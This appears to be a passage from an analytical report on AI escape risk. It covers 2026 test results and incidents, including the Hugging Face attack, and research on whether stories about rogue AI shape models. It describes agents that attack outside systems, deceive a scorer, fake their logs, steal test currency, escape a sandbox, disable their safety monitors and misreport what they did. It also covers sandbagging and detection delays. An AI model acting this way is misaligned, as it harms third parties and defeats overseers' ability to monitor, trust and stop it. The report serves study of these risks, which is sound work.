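AISI's result is evidence for Greenblatt's view. The institute gave models a difficult security task in a simulation, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on in order to reach them through it. Astra targeted simulated open-source projects outside the task and deceived their simulated developers. Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

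These rates count only successful attacks, which are what matter to the people whose software is at risk, so they reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its ability. Part of the difference between Astra and the older models may therefore be skill. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often in general, which suggests that skill does not fully explain the difference.

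Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking was sensible, and the vague reply may partly explain the attacks that followed. But Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI made the instructions explicit and limited the task to a list of local systems, so vagueness cannot explain every case.

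These figures don't predict how often Astra would attack something in ordinary use, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks and few users set tasks this hard. To estimate a more typical rate, OpenAI simulated Astra's responses to tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one per 1,600 tasks and one per 740. In one of these cases, Astra extracted a login credential for a service and used it to read messages on Slack.

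The 2026 results show that models go beyond their instructions, sometimes by attacking other systems, when a task is hard and a forbidden method would help. Such a task could give an agent a reason to leave a sandbox. It is less clearly a reason to leave its developer for good, because an agent trying to finish a task has no obvious use for freedom once the task is done.

### When a model notices the test

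A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and 7 percent of runs where it said it was a test. The model's statements may not reliably show what affected its behaviour, but such a large gap makes it hard to be reassured by good behaviour in an obvious test.

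AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its result. It argues that Astra might still try the same thing outside a simulation, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents. The incidents are stronger evidence because agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that summer, including in one of AISI's own tests. OpenAI's simulation of staff tasks also partly addresses the limitation, because it uses work that people actually wanted done and has fewer of the artificial details that can reveal a test.

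It is hard to hide a test from a capable agent. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Researchers can also read what a model writes while it reasons, to see whether it suspects it is being tested. In the cases AISI had examined by the end of 2025, a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. But this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

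A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear less dangerous than it is. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models planning to sandbag unprompted and found none, but it could detect only plans that the models wrote down.

Cheating can inflate a model's score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The institute has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Cheating is also evidence of what models are inclined to do, and perhaps better evidence than a staged scenario, because nobody designed the test to provoke it.

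### What remains untested

| Condition | Closest test so far | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to leave | Models that face replacement, retraining or a very hard task | Whether a model in ordinary use would develop a lasting wish to leave |
| A way out | Astra's control of a hardened simulated network | Whether a leading model could get its own weights out of its developer's data centre |
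| The means to keep running | Palisade's copies, on machines the researchers provided | Whether a copy could find its own machines and keep them for weeks |
| Failure of recall | *RepliBench*'s tasks on staying in place | Whether copies could survive a search by people trying to delete them |

No experiment has tested all four conditions together. Researchers mostly measure ability by ordering a model to replicate, so it needs no reason of its own, and measure inclination with fake weights or simulated targets, so it doesn't need the ability to escape for real. They have good grounds for keeping these tests separate, because an experiment that combined a model's own motive with a real way out and no reliable means of recall would be an escape.

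The condition with the least evidence is that people would fail to recall an escaped model, and researchers disagree about how hard one would be to find. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that large models need so much storage and computing power that one spreading secretly would be easy to detect, though better hardware or algorithms might change this. Exact copies of a model's weights also contain no mutations, so they would not evolve as the programs in Tierra did.

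Air and colleagues are less confident. They accept that a copy produces signs such as large file transfers and busy processors, but AI companies see these every day. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their experiments, and they cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. Copies could therefore spread faster than anyone noticed them. They would stop spreading once they ran out of vulnerable machines with the right processors, so the number of such machines matters more than the speed of copying.

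Palisade's demonstration cannot settle this, because the researchers had rented all four machines and could shut them down whenever they liked.

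## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents left their permitted bounds

In 2026 several AI developers reported that their agents had entered computer systems without permission. Unlike the models in most laboratory studies, these agents reached real systems belonging to other people, and no experimenter had arranged this. In most cases the agent was being tested or trained, and in several, people found out only days or months later.

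### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of them for several days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

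*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning.

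On the afternoon of 8 July, an agent working on one of these tasks found it could create folders in OpenAI's internal store of software packages, where other agents could see them. That evening it concluded its task was impossible and used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

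The agents soon divided up the work. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] gave out hundreds of assignments, and others set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The organisation often worked badly. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. The next morning the agents extracted data from one of the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

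About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had turned off its usual protections against hacking for the test.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and that they might not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues later concluded otherwise on both points.

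Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for whom it was the main motive. It classified about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

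OpenAI's scorer did not make this check. It verified only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

The agents were most likely to look for a way to cheat when they could not solve the task. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and the other 700 made up 7 percent:

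(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams using an official tool, and it believes this training led the agents to work in teams even when it had not given them the tool.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it would continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. But over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

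Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked entries, although the ones the investigators found were all small experiments. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automatic scorer and rarely about deceiving people, but a person reading the transcripts to find out what happened would still see the false entries.

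These findings have some weaknesses. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but say they might have missed a lie.

### How people found out

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

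Most of the attacking agents stopped before Hugging Face locked them out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large number of them, including the main organisers, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process, which they could not identify, killed these agents, because they had not expected to run out of time. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the agents were attacking another company.

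OpenAI's agents spent the following week breaking further into OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and, after contacting Hugging Face, realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. It announced this the next day.

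OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out when the technical report appeared.

| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was |
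| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package store | Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |

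The agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Wiener had warned that a machine might act too fast for people to know when to switch it off. The agents moved quickly once inside Hugging Face, but OpenAI had had several weeks to act before then. It had seen some of their activity without understanding what it meant. Like the Morris worm, the agents drew attention by overloading the system they were using.

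OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its models' reasoning during such tests. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the system better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the cases went back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

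The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. We can calculate a rate because this is one of the few cases with a known number of runs, but it applies only to the models and tasks in that test.

Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* lists Australia's Medicare portal and several US federal agencies among the other victims of AI agents. The Medicare incident happened in June, but the public did not learn of it until September.

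The theft in Engadget's headline took place on 26 June. An OpenAI agent had to install code on a test version of the Ethereum network, which charges fees in a currency that has no value outside testing. OpenAI had not given the agent any. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, the agent checked 362 addresses, found one with enough of the currency, and spent its funds. It had considered whether this was ethical and decided that it was, because the currency was worthless. It did not mention the theft when it reported that the task was complete. OpenAI discovered the theft only on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models.

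On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of a sandbox during training, reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had strengthened its security in response to the July attack, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that those improvements were insufficient. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

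OpenAI paused some of its training after both incidents. In August it suspended reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, says this pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that OpenAI has since resumed training but is keeping these models off the internet until it has stronger safeguards.

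Two more cases, in October, involved ordinary programming work at OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on the company's chat app, and the agent switched off alerts meant for the security team. This may be the literal obedience that Wiener feared, because the alerts would have been messages too. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation and is trying to determine whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

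### How the incidents compare with the stories

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the agent that took the test currency was trying to pay a fee. None of these accounts describes an agent that sought freedom or power for its own sake. Of the fictional machines, these agents most resemble Leinster's Joe, who causes chaos by trying to do his job properly.

Unlike HAL, some of the Hugging Face agents did not put their own survival first. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task, so that other agents could learn from the results. One went ahead after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". This behavior is closer to that of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, whose individual copies do not mind being switched off. But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, so they may have had little to lose.

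The agents did collect resources, as the argument from instrumental goals predicts. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed interest in login details or infrastructure that the group could share.

Nobody has reported that an agent copied its own weights elsewhere in any of these cases. The agents installed programs on Hugging Face's servers and controlled them remotely, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The incidents that companies have disclosed therefore include nothing like the escape of P-1, which copied itself from one machine to the next.

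But the agents' discoveries remained usable after the agents were stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that looked only for copied weights would miss such material.

People could switch the agents off, at least where the outcome is known. Some agents noticed that Hugging Face had cut off their access, but their reactions were mild. One decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. The October cases come closer to resistance, because people need working monitors to know when to stop an agent.

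OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, and nobody was trying to hide them, so finding copies on strangers' machines would presumably be harder.

In fiction, people usually notice quite early that something is wrong, although P-1 stays hidden for three years. In the real incidents, people took anywhere from hours to months to notice.

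| Incident | Start | What happened next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July | 2 days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| Stolen test currency | 26 June | OpenAI discovered it on 25 September | 91 days |
| Medicare portal | June | The public learned of it in September | 2 to 4 months |
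| Escape during training | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the agent | 2.5 hours |

The September response was much faster than the July one, but still slow for an agent with internet access. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The 30 minutes start when staff receive the alert, so the delay in September doesn't by itself show that anybody broke the rule.

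The incidents also involved more agents than most of the stories do. Skynet and Colossus each act as one mind, whereas the Hugging Face attackers were hundreds of separate agents that helped one another but also got in one another's way. One posted on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. A single well-organised agent might have done more damage, but it would have been easier to stop, since there would have been only one agent to shut down.

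### A small escape or a failure of supervision

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and there are good reasons to see it as a small version of the escape people have feared. The agents got out of their sandbox, recognised that they were exceeding their task, and carried on. They recruited others, broke into a second company and experimented with false records without a human telling them to. If agents will do this to pass a test, they might do more when the goal matters more to them, or when they are better at hiding what they do.

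The attack only partly met the four conditions for an escape by copying, though. The agents had a way out, but their reason for leaving would have disappeared once they passed the test. They did not show that they could keep running without OpenAI's computers, and people eventually stopped them.

Others see the attack mainly as a failure by the people running the test. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, files the attack on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks". He also quotes the technical chief of Modal, a cloud company whose service the agents used in the attack. A Modal customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet.

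OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, turned off safeguards, and did not run the monitoring it used for other work. In a test the company created afterwards, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This fits the objection of Nguyen and colleagues that calling an agent "rogue" draws attention away from the company's decisions.

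A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs very large numbers of agents. If 5 percent of agents would attack an outside system under the test settings and 0.05 percent would under the normal ones, 20,000 agents would include about 10 attackers under the normal settings instead of 1,000. Those 10 would find it harder to recruit others, but a single agent started the message board that the attackers used.

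Poor supervision explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why so many joined an attack they knew was out of bounds. OpenAI says they joined because training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the system that held the original, copied it and received a high score. Such cheating became more common as training went on.

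This explanation gives some support to both views. OpenAI chose the training exercises and failed to notice that agents were cheating on them, so it is responsible for the result. But people who worry about escape have been warning about an AI that learns something its developers did not intend and acts on it when it gets the chance.

The two views imply different ways to prevent another incident. If the cause was only a badly built sandbox, a better one should be enough. The September escape is some evidence against this, though OpenAI may not have finished the repairs. The October cases are harder to blame on a bad sandbox, because the agents were doing normal work and did not need to break out of anything. OpenAI is now also training its models to stop and ask for help when a task seems impossible, which would have given the agents in July an alternative to cheating.

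## Whether stories about rogue AI teach AI models to behave that way

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack on training exercises that rewarded cheating. Some researchers suspect that models also learn to misbehave from the text they are trained on, which includes a century of stories about machines that turn against their makers.

### How a model could take up the part

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and predicting well requires some knowledge of how different characters behave. A model trained on enough detective stories will predict that the detective names the murderer in the last chapter. In the same way, it learns to predict how an AI will behave from stories about HAL and Skynet and from articles about AI risk.

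The developer then trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training, and usually tells it that it is an AI. Suppose the model later reads in an email that somebody plans to switch it off, and its post-training included nothing similar. The most likely continuation may then be the one from the stories, in which the AI resists. Because the model is the AI whose actions it is predicting, the prediction would become its behaviour, and it could resist without any fear or ambition.

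Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) set out the hypothesis that writing about rogue AI can teach models to misbehave, and called for experiments to test it. Gwern's story about HQU and Clippy had used the idea as a plot in 2022. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has noticed that the misbehaviour found in real models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the writing may have helped to cause the behaviour. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

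Models can act on descriptions they have only read. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of the deceptive AI in published transcripts from Greenblatt's experiment with Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove that persona. But those transcripts were research records about an earlier Claude, so they matched the model much more closely than a science fiction film would.

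### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether pretraining on text about AI has this effect. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly when the stakes were high for one version, and behaving well for the other.

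The researchers then told each version that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, as Agent-4 does, and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

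| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model answering at random would score 50 percent, so the extra bad examples took the model from a slight preference for good behaviour to almost none. They had no effect on the textbook questions. This is weak evidence that more stories about rogue AI would make a model worse, though ordinary web text may already contain so many that a few more have little effect.

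Removing text about AI made a larger difference, and it did carry over. But the researchers removed news, research and ordinary discussion of AI as well as fiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from novels and films.

The good examples had by far the largest effect. Each article question had about 2,800 matching documents in which an AI did the right thing, so the training had in effect shown the model good answers before the test. The result on the textbook questions is therefore more impressive, although they cover the same general kinds of risk.

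All four versions then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on good examples. The version trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. However, when they added the bad documents only late in training, the harm remained after post-training.

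They also tried teaching good behaviour through classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories improved behaviour much less than the documents, which read like short articles and explained what an AI did in a particular situation and why. Much of the text in the stories was plot, and the AI was often a minor character. The weak effect suggests that novels about bad AIs may not teach a model much either.

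These models are far too small to work as agents, and choosing the worse of two answers is very different from breaking into a server. Each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end processor time, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that Claude Opus 4's blackmail of the fictional executive originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Thubron (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that Elon Musk replied by asking whether it was Yudkowsky's fault, then added "Maybe me too".

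Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it did not cover situations such as an agent handling a company's email. In an unfamiliar situation, they think, Claude treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that the safety training applied mainly to the character "Claude", and that the model fell back on a more general idea of an AI when it played another character.

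They also tried giving the model better examples by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

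These stories seem to have worked better than the rewritten classics, perhaps because they narrated the AI's thoughts as it decided what to do. Elsewhere in the study, training on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, but the rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its values. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what a story needs in order to help.

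Anthropic's results are good evidence that stories can improve a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that stories caused its bad behavior, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. To show the cause, Anthropic would have had to train a version of Claude on data with no text about evil AI and see whether it still blackmailed anyone.

The model's comments do not settle the matter either. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real. This counts against the idea that it was knowingly acting out a scene because nobody could get hurt. But a character in a story also believes the story is real, so a model playing that character might say so too.

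Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, so their scores are less informative than those of later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models from that summer misbehaving in other ways, by sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

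### Rules drawn from science fiction

Stories about misbehaving machines can also be used to write rules against misbehaviour. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall moments when a robot or AI made an important decision in 824 works, most of them science fiction. The model turned these moments into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers, and wrote more than 13,000 rules that would favour the better answers. One question puts the model in HAL's place when the surviving astronaut asks to come back inside.

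People judged the possible answers to 51 of the questions. They approved of what the fictional machines had done 21.2 percent of the time. A current AI model agreed with them 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when its instructions included a set of the rules. Under a prompt designed to make the model behave badly, agreement fell to 23.3 percent without the rules but only to 92.3 percent with them.

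The questions were easier than real dilemmas because the researchers counted only answers on which the human judges agreed. The language model also worked from memory and made mistakes. For example, its Skynet attacks to protect life on Earth rather than itself. Some of the rules carried over conflict from their sources. One from Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* allows a robot to start a fight in immediate self-defence, which could also justify HAL's attacks on its crew.

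The rules were in the model's instructions, so the study shows how people can use these stories but gives little evidence about what a model learns from them in pretraining. It does count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because models know these plots well enough to write questions about them and still usually prefer the answers that people prefer.

### The rival explanation: training rewards success

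Critics have told AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027* might help to bring about the disaster it describes. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training affects a model's behaviour far more than anything it reads. Claude, for instance, shows an interest in animal rights, as does its developer but few fictional robots. The group expects the main danger to come from training that rewards success at hard tasks. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that was told not to edit a certain file. The agent edited it anyway, wrote a separate program to get round a block, and then tried to persuade people to make the change.

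AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first model cheated more, but most of the difference disappeared after ordinary post-training.

The results of Tice and colleagues count against this, because a gap of 25 points survived their post-training. But they did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks, which is where AI Futures Project expects the trouble to start. Kutasov and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, found that it improved Claude's behaviour, and concluded that rewards had not caused the blackmail. Their exercises were meant to teach harmlessness, however, so the result does not rule out that programming exercises make a model's behaviour worse. They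 acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic has since trained a reward-seeking model on purpose to see how badly it would behave. An experiment like this can show that rewards can produce misbehaviour, but it can't rule out the influence of stories unless the model's training data contained none.

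The two explanations may each account for different behaviour. Stories are a plausible source of the blackmail. Rewards explain the attack on Hugging Face much better than stories do, because the agents were mostly trying to learn how a scorer worked, which is not a typical goal for a rogue AI in fiction.

A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argued for a third possibility, that instrumental goals explain resistance to shutdown in both fiction and real machines. If so, the stories and the models would resemble each other even if neither had influenced the other.

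### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate the effects of stories and rewards by training four models. They would train two on ordinary text and two on text with stories about rogue AI removed. They would then train one model from each pair with rewards for finishing a task by any means, and the other without rewarding cheating.

| Model | Misbehaviour if stories are the cause | Misbehaviour if rewards are the cause |
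|---|---|---|
| No rogue AI in its reading, no reward for cheating | Low | Low |
| Rogue AI in its reading, no reward for cheating | High | Low |
| No rogue AI in its reading, rewards for cheating | Low | High |
| Both | High | High |

If only one of the second and third models misbehaved, that would settle the question. If neither did but the fourth model did, both causes would be necessary. Rewards might teach a model to persist no matter what, while stories gave it ideas about how. If the first model misbehaved as well, that would support the writer's view that resistance simply follows from having a goal.

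The models would have to be capable enough to work as agents, so that researchers could watch what they did instead of asking them to choose between two answers. Training models that capable would make the experiment expensive. At $2 an hour, one of Tice and colleagues' runs would cost about $40,000, and a leading model costs far more to train.

A test that needs no new training would be to have an existing model play a human employee whom the company plans to dismiss. If the model learned resistance from stories about AI, it should resist less often when it plays a person than when it plays an AI. Developers could also measure misbehaviour at intervals during training. Any effect of stories should be present by the end of pretraining, whereas any effect of rewards should grow as training with rewards continues.

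### Removing the stories from training data

If stories make models worse, AI companies could leave them out of the training data. The strictest proposal that Transformer describes would remove every text that presents powerful AI as likely to turn against people, including science fiction, safety research and news. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining data, so a broad filter removes a lot of text unrelated to killer robots.

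A model trained this way would know less about the risk, so it could not properly answer a member of the public who asked how an AI might escape, and it would be less useful to safety researchers. One commenter on Turner's essay wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help make much more powerful systems safe, and did not see how it could do that without knowing how such systems fail. Another participant replied that the worry was that repeatedly reading that AIs deceive might make a model more likely to deceive, not that the model might find out about deception.

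The filter might also not work for long. Another commenter pointed out that a model can understand self-preservation without having read about HAL. If resisting shutdown helps with almost any task, a capable model could work that out for itself.

Some researchers want a narrower filter for a different reason. Alek Westover of Redwood Research would remove discussions of the security measures that developers use against their own models. A model trying to evade those measures would then have to work out how by itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that revealed the attempt. His filter would not remove novels or most of the public debate about AI risk.

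Companies could instead keep the stories and label them during training as examples of bad behaviour. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 percent of the harmful text, whereas a model trained on labelled examples might learn to recognise unlabelled ones. Adding good examples is simpler still, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it worked much better than filtering. Combining it with filtering gave about the same result as adding good examples alone, so the developer of such a model would have little reason to remove anything. Adding good examples did, however, lower the average score on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

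None of these proposals requires people to stop writing about rogue AI. Turner added a notice to his essay telling readers to "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other words. AI Futures Project likewise describes its own scenario as a tiny part of the total. Another reader of Turner's essay observed that to keep the training data clean, everyone would have had to stop writing about the subject before *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

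## How escape stories affect the public and governments

People grow up on the same stories that AI models are trained on. Some critics say that stories of escaped machines make people fear the wrong thing and overlook the harm AI is already doing. Others say the stories make a real risk easy to laugh off. Researchers have looked for effects on the public with surveys, counts of newspaper articles and experiments. The evidence about governments includes two well-known anecdotes about presidents who watched a film.

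### What people tell pollsters

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked British people about eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. A market research firm put the questions to 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the UK population. People who had not heard of AI skipped the questions about it. The idea closest to escape was that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us".

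| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |

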